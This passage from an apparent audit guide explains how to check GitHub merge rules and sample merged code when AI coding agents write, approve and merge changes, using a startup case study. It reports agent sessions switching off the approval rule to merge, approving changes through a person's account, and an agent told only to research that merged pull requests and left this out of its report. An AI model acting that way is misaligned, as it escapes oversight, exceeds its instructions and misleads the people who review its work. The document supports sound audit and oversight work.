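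Limiting approvals to low-risk paths helps, but a file's type or folder doesn't reliably indicate its risk. Allowing `*.md` would include the agents' instruction files, and allowing everything in `docs/` could include `CODEOWNERS`. SVG images can contain scripts. The shop could reasonably let Copilot approve corrections to a folder of plain help text, after checking that nothing in the folder runs or instructs an agent. For anything that runs, these gaps are reason enough to keep a person's approval, however well the agent reviews code.

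### A configuration in which agent approvals do not count

GitHub has no single setting that ignores approvals from agents. The shop can get the same result for its login service by combining several:

1. **Give the agent its own identity.** The login agent works through a GitHub App that can write code and open pull requests but has no administration or workflow permission. No agent may use the credentials of a person who can approve, because GitHub would record its approval as that person's.
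2. **Make every code owner a person.** The `CODEOWNERS` file assigns every path to a team of people, and `.github/` and the instruction files to a smaller team. The auditor checks the members of both teams for service accounts. An agent's approval may still add to the total, but it cannot replace the code owner's.
3. **Require fresh approvals and genuine checks.** The ruleset dismisses stale approvals, requires approval of the latest push, and accepts check results only from the expected app. The login tests run from a workflow in another repository.
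4. **Let only people edit the rules.** The organisation's owners set the main rules in an organisation-level ruleset, which repository administrators cannot edit from the repository's settings. No agent acts through an owner's account, and the owners' own changes to the rules leave a dated history.
5. **Keep the bypass list short.** It contains one emergency team of people, whose members can bypass the rules only through a pull request.

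This still allows a code owner to ask the login agent for a change and then approve it. A company that has promised review by two people can use the required reviewer rule to demand two approvals from the human team. That satisfies SLSA's option of two different reviewers, but the rule applies by branch and file, so it would also cover pull requests that people write. On a three-person team, everyone would have to take part in every human-written change.

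A less demanding alternative is a required check that fails when the only human approver is also the person who started the agent. The check needs a reliable record of who started the agent, and the agent must not be able to edit the record or the check. If the company has not promised two reviewers, it can accept one code owner's approval and say so in its policy.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* requires at least one approval, both rules on later changes, up-to-date branches, passing checks and code scanning results. It forbids bypassing required pull requests but leaves code-owner approval optional. An organisation could meet this standard with an agent giving the one required approval, so compliance is not evidence that people review the agents' work.

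### Testing the gate

The tests in this section check whether GitHub refuses a merge when exactly one condition is missing. They need a scratch repository, the agent's account and at least three people's accounts, none of which has administrator rights or is on the bypass list. An administrator can export a repository's ruleset and import it into the scratch repository, as GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* describes. Organisation rulesets may not cover the scratch repository, so the auditor should compare the active rules on both repositories before starting.

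As in the permission tests, the auditor starts with something that should succeed, here a pull request that meets every condition. The refusals below assume the shop's configuration with one required approval:

| Forbidden merge | Expected refusal |
|---|---|
| The agent's pull request has only another agent's approval | GitHub still requires a code owner's approval |
| The only approval on Copilot's pull request comes from the person who requested it | GitHub does not count it |
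| An agent pushes a commit after a code owner approves | GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge |
| A developer adds a commit to an agent's pull request and then gives the only approval | GitHub requires approval from someone else |
| The agent's account reports a pass for a test that has not run | GitHub rejects the result because it came from the wrong source |
| A pull request changes a workflow so that a test is skipped, and an owner from the wrong team approves | GitHub requires approval from an owner of `.github/` |
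| A pull request adds the agent to `CODEOWNERS`, and the agent's is the only approval | GitHub applies the old file and requires an owner it names |
| Two changes pass separately but fail together in the merge queue | The queue does not merge the change that fails |
| An unapproved pull request targets `release/2026/november` | GitHub requires an approval, as it does for main |
| An administrator outside the emergency team merges without an approval | GitHub refuses |

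The developer in the fourth test should be a code owner. Otherwise, the missing code-owner approval will block the merge and the test won't check the latest-push rule. The auditor should also use the agent's account to try to create a release tag on an unmerged commit. If this works, the agent could bypass the approval and merge rules without merging anything.

If Copilot's approvals are on, three more pull requests are worth trying: one that Copilot cloud agent wrote, one that mixes allowed and forbidden paths, and one that changes only a file Copilot does not review. Under the shop's configuration, none should merge without a code owner's approval. The auditor can repeat the tests in the scratch repository with the code-owner rule off to see what Copilot's approval does by itself.

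The auditor should retry at least one refused merge through every route the company uses, including the web page, the API, automatic merging and any third-party queue. A queue that is exempt from a rule can merge a change that GitHub would refuse to merge for a person. The auditor should also save the reason shown in the merge box for each refusal, because a merge refused for an unrelated reason doesn't test the rule.

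## Testing past merges against the records

A gate that blocks every forbidden merge today may have let some through last month. On 29 September, a script at Bashi AI set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. An auditor who exported the settings before and after the merge would have seen the same rule.

GitHub's records of past enforcement are incomplete. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rule suites* describes a log of the times GitHub checked a change against an organisation's rules. Each entry gives the account, the branch, the commits before and after, the time, and the result (pass, fail or bypass). A request covers one day by default and can reach back a month at most. It also needs write permission for administration settings, so an administrator has to export the log for the auditor. If somebody merged a change while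 a rule was off, the log would probably show a pass, because the change broke no active rule. The auditor should therefore check that no rule is missing from the full entry, which lists the rules GitHub evaluated.

The organisation's audit log is another source. It records merges and submitted or dismissed reviews, according to GitHub's *Pull request events now included in the audit log* (2021). But Bashi AI's GitHub plan did not include API access to this log, and other small companies may have the same limitation.

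SLSA avoids the problem by requiring that the controls in force be recorded at the time of each change. A team that kept no such records cannot create them afterwards, but the auditor can still check whether each merge had the approval and the test result that the rules were supposed to guarantee.

### The merge test

Manji sets out a test for this that a script can run on every merged pull request. A merge passes if an account other than the author's approved the head commit before the merge, and if the required check on that same commit also passed before the merge. The script works as follows:

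1. Read the pull request's author, the time of the merge (`merged_at`) and the ID of the head commit (`headRefOid`).
2. List the reviews. Keep those with the `state` `APPROVED`, a `user` other than the author, and a `submitted_at` time before the merge. Drop an approval if the same reviewer replaced it with a later review before the merge.
3. Look for a remaining approval whose `commit_id` matches the head commit. If there is none, the approval half fails.
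4. List every run of the required check on the head commit (`head_sha`) with a `started_at` time before the merge. If there is none, the check half fails.
5. Take the run that started last. The check half passes if its `conclusion` is `success` and its `completed_at` time is before the merge.
6. Pass the merge if both halves pass. Otherwise, record the reason, such as an approval of an earlier commit or a test that was still running.

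The script has to use the pull request's head commit, not the commit on the main branch. Many teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into a new one with a different ID. A script that looked for approvals of the new commit would mark all of these merges as failures. If the branch has a merge queue, the auditor also needs the queue's test results, which refer to yet another commit.

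Dismissed approvals stay in a pull request's history, so a careless count will include them. In Bashi AI's last three weeks, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because the head commit had changed. In 29 cases the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. An approval that was valid at the time of the merge can also appear as dismissed, and the audit log may show whether the merge or the dismissal came first.

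Reruns cause a different error. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for check runs* explains that a request returns only the latest runs unless the script sets `filter` to `all`. If a test passed before a merge and somebody reran it the day after the merge, the script would by default retrieve only the second run and wrongly report that nobody had tested the change before merging it.

The script must also read every page of results. GitHub lists reviews from oldest to newest and returns 30 items per page by default, so a script that stops after the first page can miss the final approval. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) had to exclude 2,107 Copilot pull requests that lacked a recorded ending, 1,334 of which had hit a 30-event limit in the data.

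The test is stricter than branch protection because it rejects checks that GitHub marks as "skipped" or "neutral". The auditor should list merges that fail for this reason separately, since branch protection may have worked as configured. Some tools report results as commit statuses, which GitHub stores separately from check runs, so the script may need to read both.

The approver's account type is also worth saving because GitHub can count Copilot's approvals. The `type` field identifies bot accounts, but it is still `User` if an agent approves a change with a developer's credentials.

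#### When the test results expire

Auditors now have much less time to run the half of the test that relies on check records. GitHub's *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026) announced that from 1 October, these records would follow each repository's retention setting, which is 90 days by default. GitHub previously kept them for more than 400 days. Raising the setting does not restore deleted records, and public repositories cannot raise it above 90 days.

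The online shop's audit covers July to September. If the auditor starts on 5 December and the shop uses GitHub's default retention period, GitHub will have removed the test results from before about 6 September, which cover most of the audit period. The auditor should report those merges as untestable, not as failures. Reviews last longer, because GitHub does not let anyone delete a submitted review. A company can avoid the gap by exporting its check runs every month or running the whole test on a schedule.

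#### What a pass establishes

A pass means the evidence exists, not that a rule required it. At Bashi AI, 103 merges passed during a period when administrators could have merged without any approval. The test also covers only two conditions. If policy requires a code owner's approval or two reviewers, the auditor has to add that check to the script.

### One passing and one failing merge

Both of these merges happened at Bashi AI on 14 October. Agents had built a redesign of the product's front end as a stack, a chain of pull requests each targeting the branch of the one below. Only the bottom one, #1337, targeted main. All times are in UTC.

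| Event | #1337, into main | #1344, into a working branch |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 17:51:59, for the head commit | Between 17:05 and 17:15, for an earlier commit |
| Required check starts | 18:06:05 | 17:27:29 |
| Required check passes | 18:06:30 | After the merge |
| Merge | 18:06:44 | 17:16:56 |
| Result | Pass | Fail on both halves |

The check on #1337 finished 14 seconds before the merge. It took only 25 seconds because, since 7 October, the required check had been a final job that ran after the tests and reported their combined result. A short run therefore doesn't mean that somebody skipped the tests, but the auditor needs to know which jobs the check depended on at the time.

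An agent merged #1344 with a head commit that nobody had approved or tested. A quick look at the page could miss this, because an engineer had approved the pull request a few minutes before the merge. At 17:16:47, the agent then merged #1345, the pull request above it, into #1344's branch, which added the new head commit. It merged #1344 nine seconds later. The new commit's check passed, but it began more than ten minutes after the merge.

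### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

Bashi AI builds software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. It has three engineers, including Manji, who ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel through the technical lead's account. The session that submitted approvals had first reviewed the other engineers' pull requests itself.

The company required every change to main and every release to production to go through a pull request with approval from someone other than the author and a passing required check. It deliberately left merges between working branches out of this rule. Manji associates 657 of the 786 merged pull requests with agents. Of these, 229 carried an agent's marker, and the other 428 had no marker but came from the lead's account, which agent sessions nearly always used.

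Manji divides the twelve weeks into three periods and applies the merge test to each, leaving out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates dependencies:

| Period | Merges | Head commit approved in time | Check passed in time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
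| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

During setup, the team usually tested its changes but seldom approved them. Of the 391 merges, 264 had no approval from anyone other than the author, and 22 had one for an earlier commit. Most of these merges predate the rule, so they do not show that the team broke it. After 3 October, every merge into main passed.

Combining the periods would give a pass rate of 57%, which does not describe any of them. An auditor should report the results by period and by destination branch, with the date each rule took effect.

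### Why evidence was missing

From 28 September onwards, 24 merges failed the test. Seventeen went into main or production, and seven into working branches. Manji checked that none of the 24 failed only because GitHub no longer had a record.

The 17 merges into main or production lacked a timely approval because agents had suspended enforcement of the approval rule. This began during setup on 25 September. At 12:59, an agent session extended the rule to administrators. At 14:03, another session removed the extension, and it and its subagents merged nine pull requests before restoring the extension at 16:19. The next suspension was the ten-second change on 29 September. From 30 September, during a security repair that the team had logged as an emergency, a merge script switched off the rule for administrators before each merge and switched it back on immediately afterwards.

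Thirteen of the 17 received approval after the merge, and the other four never did. The auditor should treat the two groups separately. Manji expects an auditor to assess them under SOC 2's provisions for emergency changes, where a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure is a different finding from no approval.

An auditor can find such episodes by working backwards from the merge test. Each unapproved merge into a protected branch should match a bypass or a change to the rules, and at Bashi AI all 17 matched a rule change recorded in the transcripts. A merge that matches neither suggests that the settings history is incomplete. The auditor should also check who changed the rule and whether the emergency record existed before the first merge, since a team could write one afterwards to hide that it was missing.

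**A script that misread failed checks** also merged four pull requests on 1 October. After a failed job had run again, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the required check on its head commit, and treated the tests as passed. Three of the pull requests had a completed, failed run of the required check, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main, so the changes themselves may have been harmless.

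Branch protection would have been a second barrier, but it was off for the emergency. The team's change log recorded all four merges as passed. An auditor who relied on that log would have missed the failures, so it is better to read the check runs directly. The team has since corrected the script to read the required check.

The remaining seven failures were **merges into unprotected branches**, six of them in the stack on 14 October. An agent used a single command to merge seven pull requests in 58 seconds, from the top of the stack down. Only the first passed the test, because its head commit had not changed. Each of the other six received a new commit from the merge before it, as #1344 did. GitHub did not dismiss their old approvals or wait for new tests, because branch protection covered only main and production.

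These merges broke no rule at Bashi AI, and the gate worked when the combined change reached main. GitHub dismissed the earlier approval of #1337, and the engineer approved the new version before the merge. But that version changed 1,325 lines in 56 files, and an auditor cannot tell from the records whether the engineer examined the whole as closely as the separate parts. An auditor who credits the seven earlier approvals would be relying on reviews of changes that differed slightly from what reached main.

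The team could have prevented most of these failures by denying agents access to the rules and extending the rules to more branches. The failures also show why it is risky for an auditor to start from the team's own list of incidents. The merge test found all 24 from GitHub's records, and the transcripts and change log were needed only to explain them.

### The account that acted and the person who decided

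All 263 merges into main during the enforced period passed the test, but for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent session had submitted from the lead's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent's marker, so an agent had helped write the change and an agent had submitted the approval. GitHub's records showed these changes as one engineer's work approved by another.

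The company cannot show who decided to accept these 71 changes, 43 of which had reached production by the end of the study. The evidence does not support reporting them as merges that no person approved, because Manji sometimes decided to accept a change and had a session submit the approval. At other times, Manji told a session to review the change critically and left the decision to it. Both produced the same record on GitHub. Nobody noted which was which, and Manji says the split is now unknown.

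The other 192 merges are not a human-only comparison group, even though their approvals came from the two engineers' accounts. The transcripts did not cover those accounts, and one of the engineers reported using agents to draft reviews, then checking the findings before posting them.

Written instructions are not good evidence of a decision either. On 19 August, Manji told an agent to research a question and take no action, but the agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. It did not mention this in its report, and the team found out through a routine query. An auditor relying on the instruction would have concluded that the agent merged nothing, while one relying on the merge record would have concluded that the technical lead merged both pull requests.

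The study covers one repository at one startup, and its enforced period lasted only two weeks, so the 27% is weak evidence about other companies. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered questions, and wrote the paper with an AI's help. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The counts from GitHub's records are less open to these doubts than the explanations, although Manji suggests that having one of the engineers rerun the script would be a stronger check. An approval submitted through a person's account looks the same whether a person or an agent submitted it. This finding should apply elsewhere because it depends on how GitHub records reviews.

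#### What public data can show

Chung and Hassan faced the same problem working from public data. They reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests submitted by five agents, mostly in the second and third quarters of 2025. They classified the approver as an agent in 54 of the merged pull requests (0.24%).

"Approver" here means the account that merged the change, whether or not it reviewed it. Chung and Hassan counted an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "bot", "copilot" or "claude". Many of these accounts were general automation, such as GitHub Actions, rather than the agent that wrote the code.

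In 33 of the 54 cases, a person had reviewed the change before the bot merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review phase. Agents may not have decided even these merges, because a person could have told GitHub to merge the change automatically once its tests passed, or could have waived the review. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as the maximum number of merges in their data that agents could have decided alone.

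That limit holds only for merges by accounts that look like bots. Agents or their scripts performed or set up at least 310 of the 317 merges made from the lead's account at Bashi AI between 28 September and 16 October. Chung and Hassan's method would presumably have attributed all 317 to a human, so a company whose agents use people's accounts can't rely on their low count.

#### A record that would settle the question

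The company needs a record of the decision, and the agent must not be able to create that record. The simplest such record is an approval from a person's account whose credentials no agent can use. The approval already includes the commit and the time, so the company only has to show that the person submitted it. If an agent must submit approvals, the person can confirm each one, with its pull request and commit ID, in a separate system that the agent cannot write to. Either record would show who accepted the change, but not how carefully they had read it.

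Teams sometimes add the agent's session number to the review instead. This helps an auditor find the transcript, but the agent can enter any number unless the review comes from the agent's own account.

The audit log may help narrow down who performed a past merge. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, events that involve a token include the type of authentication and a hash of the token (a fixed code computed from it). If the inventory links that token to an agent, the auditor can find the other actions that used it. But a developer and an agent may share a token on the same laptop, and even when they don't, the log cannot show who decided to merge. A dated message in which the lead accepts the particular commit would be better evidence, provided the agent could not have written it.

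The table below adapts Manji's list of questions an auditor is likely to ask about a merge, with the GitHub fields that help answer them.

| Question | GitHub's record | What remains unknown | What else to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The review's `user`, `state` and `submitted_at` | Whether a person or an agent decided | The record of the decision, and the session that submitted the approval |
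| Did they approve the version that the team merged? | The review's `commit_id` and the pull request's head commit | How far a review of a combined change covered its parts | The destination of every merge, and the approval of the final combined version |
| Did the required tests pass first? | The check run's `head_sha`, `started_at`, `completed_at` and `conclusion` | What the check tested at that time | A dated list of the jobs in the check |
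| Did anything bypass the process? | Current branch protection | Earlier settings, and merges into unprotected branches | Every change to the rules, with its time and reason |
| Who merged it? | The pull request's `merged_by` and `merged_at` | Whether an agent did it, and on whose instruction | The session or script, and the instruction it received |

The auditor should also read the text of the approvals (`body`), because the merge test ignores it. Just after the study's cutoff, an engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that somebody first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged through the lead's account without the fix. A reviewer who wants a condition to hold has to request changes and approve only once the author has made them.

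## Sampling merged code for security flaws

A merge can have a timely approval and a passing test and still bring a security flaw into the main branch. Somebody has to read the code to find the flaw, which is slow, so the auditor needs to choose which changes to read and to know what they can conclude if they find no flaws.

The auditor looks mainly for six kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | Example at the online shop | Where to look |
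|---|---|---|
| Injection | Text from the search box becomes part of a database command, so a visitor can change what the command does | Code that builds queries, commands or file paths from outside text |
| Missing permission check | One customer can open another's invoice | Anything that looks up a record by a number the user supplies |
| Exposed secret | A test file contains the real payment key | Settings, tests, logs and scripts |
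| Risky dependency | The agent adds a package with a known flaw, or one whose contents the publisher can swap | Dependency lists, lock files and workflow files |
| Excessive container privileges | A container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) has administrator rights, which an intruder would inherit | Dockerfiles and deployment settings |
| Weakened test | The agent deletes a login test that it could not get to pass | Test files and workflows |

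The owner of an exposed secret has to replace it, because deleting it from the code leaves it in the old commit, where anyone who can read the repository's history can still find it. A weakened test may do no harm when it merges, but it can let a later flaw through unnoticed.

### A change that passes its tests

Suppose somebody at the shop opens an issue saying that customers should be able to download their invoices. The agent adds this Python code to the payment service:

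```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def download_invoice(number):
    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(number)
    return send_file(invoice.pdf_path)
```

It also writes three tests, all of which pass. In the first, a logged-in customer asks for their own invoice, number 1041, and gets it. In the second, a visitor who hasn't logged in is sent to the login page. In the third, a customer asks for an invoice that doesn't exist and gets a "not found" error.

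The invoice number comes from the web address, which the customer can edit. The `@login_required` line confirms only that the customer has logged in, the next-to-last line fetches the invoice with that number, and the last line sends it. The code never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer, so a customer can change 1041 to 1042 and read a stranger's name, address and purchases.

The repair is to search only among the customer's own invoices:

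```python
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
        number=number, customer_id=current_user.id
    ).first_or_404()
```

The missing test would log in as a second customer, request invoice 1041 and check that the response is "not found". A coverage report, which lists the lines that the tests ran, would not have revealed the flaw, because the three tests ran every line of the function and the flaw was a condition that nobody had written.

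### What studies of agent code have found

There are no good figures for how often the agents of late 2026 write flaws like this. Most of the research uses the AIDev data, so it covers Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code only as they were up to August 2025. In January 2026, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* described what happened to the security-related pull requests in that data. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) scanned a smaller set for new flaws, and *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) looked at riskier kinds of file. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the agents' code with people's. *SWE-chat* (2026) made a similar comparison, using data from developers' own sessions with agents instead.

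| Study | Sample | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* | 1,293 security-related pull requests | Maintainers merged 61.5% of those they closed | 634 pull requests, for merge rates and review times only |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 675 security-related pull requests | 15.4% added at least one scanner finding | None for flaws |
| Sakib and colleagues | 4,022 pull requests with changes to high-risk files | 38.9% had at least one "smell", a pattern that suggests a risk | None, though they traced who added each genuine secret |
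| Kraishan | 8,933 pull requests, 1,225 of them by people | 2.9% of agents' and 4.6% of people's had a security smell | Yes, from repositories where agents also worked |
| *SWE-chat* | Commits from developers' sessions | Almost wholly agent-written commits had about 3.8 times the human-only rate of scanner findings | Yes |

The January study reported merge rates but did not measure flaws. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the agents' security-related pull requests and 77.3% of their others, but most of that difference comes from the mix of agents rather than from extra caution about security. Codex opened nearly two-thirds of all the pull requests but few of the security-related ones, and maintainers merged about 86% of each kind. The merge rate for security-related pull requests was 5.9 percentage points lower than for others for Copilot and 3.7 points lower for Devin, but slightly higher for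 Codex and Cursor. Only Claude Code had a large gap, at 15 points, and it opened few of the pull requests.

Rabbi and colleagues came closer to measuring what an auditor wants to know by counting only the findings that each change added. They ran Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for risky patterns, on each repository before and after the change. According to their breakdown by agent and outcome, 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14%) added a finding, as did 29 of the 219 that maintainers rejected (13%). The similar rates suggest that these flaws were not why maintainers rejected changes.

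The overall ranking of flaw types is also misleading. Inefficient search patterns, which can freeze a service when it processes certain text, make up 306 of the 853 findings (36%), but 289 of those were in rejected Copilot pull requests. In merged pull requests by Copilot, Devin and Codex, the most common finding was path traversal, where outside text can make a program open a file it should not. An auditor should count flawed pull requests as well as individual flaws, because one pull request can contain a hundred findings.

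The 38.9% from Sakib and colleagues is the most alarming number in the table, but according to their poster, they examined only high-risk files, such as workflow settings, infrastructure files, shell scripts and files that hold secrets. Of the 8,701 smells, 7,160 concerned the supply chain, mostly packages installed without a fixed version, or workflow steps and container images whose publishers can change what a version label points to. These are real weaknesses, but they cause harm only if somebody tampers with the package or the image, and there is no human baseline to show whether agents are more prone to them than people. Another 835 smells involved excessive privileges, such as containers that run as administrator.

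Two language models judged the file changes, and the researchers kept anything that either model flagged. On 376 file changes that people had labelled, 91% of the flags were correct, but the models found only 78% of the smells.

The results on secrets are more directly useful. Of 294 apparent secrets, 74 were genuine. People had added 50 of these and agents 24, so the auditor should read the whole pull request and not just the agent's commits. The researchers do not say how many credentials each group handled, so the counts don't show that people are more careless. For 60 of the 74, neither a reviewer nor a security tool left a warning. The poster's chart labels those 60 "silently removed", so somebody may have noticed a few of them without saying so.

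The two studies that compare flaws in agents' and people's code reached opposite results. Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns such as passwords written into the code, and found fewer in the agents' work. Such pattern searches are fragile. An early version of one pattern mistook ordinary import lines for path traversal and inflated that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. These searches also could not have found the shop's invoice flaw. *SWE-chat*, which found more flaws in the agents' code, used Semgrep on commits that may never have gone through a pull request, whereas Kraishan studied code from public projects with more than 100 stars. Neither study assigned tasks at random, so agents and people may have done different kinds of work.

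Averages across agents also hide large differences. In Kraishan's data, 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests had a smell, compared with 1.6% of Cursor's. But Claude Code's were typically 495 lines long and Cursor's 96, and longer changes have more room for flaws. The analysis included only 241 of Claude Code's pull requests.

None of this gives an auditor an expected rate of security flaws for a particular company. The newest models may make fewer of these mistakes or different ones, and the best way to find out is to sample the company's own merged code.

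### What GitHub's automatic scans cover

Before reading any code, the auditor should know what the scanners have already checked. Since October 2025, GitHub has scanned the code that Copilot cloud agent writes. In June 2026, GitHub announced in *Security validation for third-party coding agents* that the same checks also cover other agents that work directly in repositories on GitHub, including Claude and Codex. The checks are on by default and need no paid security licence. When a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the pull request.

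| Check | What it looks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool | Known kinds of flaw in the languages it supports | Other languages, and rules particular to the business |
| Dependency check | New dependencies with a malware warning or a flaw rated High or Critical | Lower-rated flaws, older dependencies, and malware that nobody has reported |
| Secret scanning | Keys, tokens and other credentials | Passwords with no recognisable format |
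| Copilot code review | Anything the reviewing model considers a problem | Problems in large or complex changes especially |

GitHub announced these checks only for agents working on its platform, so an auditor shouldn't assume that they ran on work from a Claude Code session on a developer's laptop. The repository's own code scanning may cover such work, but that is a separate setting.

Administrators can also turn off individual checks. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) mentions slow CodeQL analysis as a reason, and GitHub's settings page also lists conflicts with other security products. The auditor should therefore ask for dated evidence that the checks were on during the audit period. GitHub records each analysis and Copilot's response to it in the session log. Reading the logs for a few of the sampled changes is worthwhile because an agent that tries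 to fix a problem doesn't always succeed.

GitHub said in June that the checks had prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities. It did not say how many changes it had scanned or how many flaws the checks had missed, so readers cannot judge from this number how well the checks work.

A newer GitHub feature covers some of the files that CodeQL cannot analyse. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) introduced it in July. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, the feature has its own setting, and its availability depends on who owns the repository and whether it is public. Help Net Security's *GitHub just made it much harder to ship a vulnerable pull request* lists shell scripts, Dockerfiles, PHP and Terraform (files that describe cloud infrastructure) among the additions, which should help with the kinds of file Sakib and colleagues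 examined. During internal testing, more than 80% of developers' feedback on the findings was positive, which suggests that the alerts are useful but does not measure how many flaws the scanner missed.

Copilot code review provides a second check on the agent's code, but that check may not be independent. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection with agents, acknowledges that a model family may overlook the same kinds of flaws it tends to write. It recommends using several reviewing agents, potentially built on different models. GitHub's *Application card* advises customers to supplement Copilot's reviews with careful human review.

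The scans would probably all miss the shop's invoice flaw, which is a design mistake like the browser counter in the login example. The rule that an invoice belongs to one customer may not be written anywhere a scanner could read it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes tests by DryRun, which sells security scanning. Many of the flaws in those tests began as design decisions that the agents then implemented.

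### Choosing which changes to read

The auditor chooses changes much as they chose repositories, by reading every high-consequence change and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose 620 changes reached the main branches of the shop's login and payment repositories between July and September. Before reading any code, the auditor writes down what makes a change high-consequence:

- It touches login, permissions, payments or customers' data.
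- It edits a workflow, a container, a deployment setting or a dependency list.
- It removes, skips or loosens a test.
- It adds more than 1,000 lines.
- It failed the merge test, or only an agent approved it.
- A scanner reported a problem that nobody resolved.

Size is on the list because Sakib and colleagues' judges flagged 53.6% of the pull requests with 1,000 lines or more. A random draw also treats a very large change as a single item, even though it may contain more code than fifty small ones.

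If 120 changes meet at least one of these conditions, the auditor reads all 120. If that is too many, the auditor can narrow the conditions or draw a separate sample from this group, and should say so in the report. Stopping after the first 60 would exclude the rest only because of their order.

The auditor numbers the other 500 changes and uses a random number generator to pick the sample. The auditor saves the numbered list and the generator's seed (its starting value) so that someone else can repeat the draw. A change stays in the sample even if it turns out to be long or boring, because replacing it with an easier one would make the result look more certain than it is.

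The auditor needs to report the results for the two groups separately. A finding that three of the 120 high-consequence changes had a flaw involves no sampling, because all 120 were reviewed, though the reviewer may have missed others. For the remaining 500 changes, the auditor can only estimate from a sample how many had a flaw.

### What 59 clean changes prove

Suppose 5% of the 500 changes have a flaw. A change drawn at random then has a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance of drawing 59 clean ones in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. If the true rate were 5% or higher, the auditor would get such a clean sample less than one time in twenty. A clean sample of 59 therefore lets the auditor say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 5%. With 58 changes the chance is 5.1%, which just misses the usual threshold.

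For another rate *p*, the auditor needs the smallest *n* that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ less than 0.05. That gives 29 changes for a rate of 10%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%. (These numbers suit a large population. With only 500 changes to draw from, somewhat fewer would do.)

Even after a clean sample of 59, the 500 changes could contain more than twenty with flaws, since the rate could be just under 5%. The sample is also far too small to show whether the shop's agents write safer code than its developers, because distinguishing Kraishan's 2.9% from 4.6% takes thousands of changes.

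If the true rate is 3%, a sample of 59 changes has about an 83% chance of including at least one flawed change. Finding one raises the upper limit on the rate from 5% to about 8%, and the auditor cannot restore the 5% limit by replacing that change with another. An auditor who expects to find a flaw can choose 93 changes at the start, which supports the 5% limit if at most one is flawed.

Missed flaws weaken the result much more, because the arithmetic holds only if the reader notices every flaw. If the reader would notice only half of them, 59 apparently clean changes support a limit of about 10%, and the auditor would need 119 to bring it back to 5%.

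The auditor can check this assumption by having a colleague plant known flaws in copies of ten old changes and mix them in with the sample. A reader who finds seven of the ten has a detection rate of roughly 70%, which raises the 5% limit to about 7% (5% divided by 0.7). Ten is too few for a precise figure, but most audits assume a rate of 100% without testing it. The planted flaws should include missing checks as well as obvious passwords, since a reader may be good at finding one and poor at finding the other.

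### A reading order

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* sets out a ten-minute routine for reviewing an agent's change. GitHub's blog archive lists the guide in May 2026, and the guide cites a study from January of that year, so its advice is recent enough to cover agents that open their own pull requests.

The guide is for reviewers who can still block a merge. An auditor arrives later and can adapt it like this:

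1. Read the task and the list of changed files. If the purpose won't fit into one sentence, allow more time.
2. Read the changes to tests, workflows and build scripts. Look for deleted, renamed or skipped tests, lower coverage requirements, and steps that now run only under certain conditions. Look also for `|| true` after a command, which makes a failure count as a success.
3. Read the changes to dependencies, containers and settings, checking for loose version numbers, administrator rights and anything that resembles a key.
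4. Trace the important paths through the code, from the outside input to the result. Try zero, the largest allowed value and an empty one, and look for a permission check on every branch.
5. Search the repository for existing code that does the same job as any new helper function. Duplicated security checks are the main worry, because a later fix may reach only one copy.
6. If the change touches a workflow that calls a language model, trace the untrusted input to it.
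7. Run the new tests on the old code. A test for a bug fix should fail there, and one that passes does not test the fix.

Step 3 is an addition based on the kinds of flaw that Sakib and colleagues found. The auditor checks tests and workflows before the application code because they determine how far passing checks can be trusted. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a pass gives no independent assurance when an agent edits the workflow that tests its own change and the change merges without formal review, which is more likely when an agent wrote it. GitHub tells reviewers to block any weakening of the tests until somebody justifies it. The auditor looks for that justification in the pull request and, if there isn't one, asks the person who approved the change.

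GitHub suggests spending about three minutes on tracing and following the single most critical path. That is sensible for a reviewer with a dozen pull requests waiting, but the sampling arithmetic is valid only if the auditor would notice a flaw anywhere in the change. The auditor should follow every path that starts with outside input or ends with private data, money or a command, and should review the fiftieth change as carefully as the first. Reading in short sessions and recording how long each change took can help.

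For the invoice change, steps 2 and 3 find no problems. Step 7 is falsely reassuring. The test that downloads invoice 1041 fails on the old code, as it should, but that is because the download page didn't exist yet. Only the tracing in step 4 shows that the customer supplies the invoice number and that nothing checks whose invoice it is.

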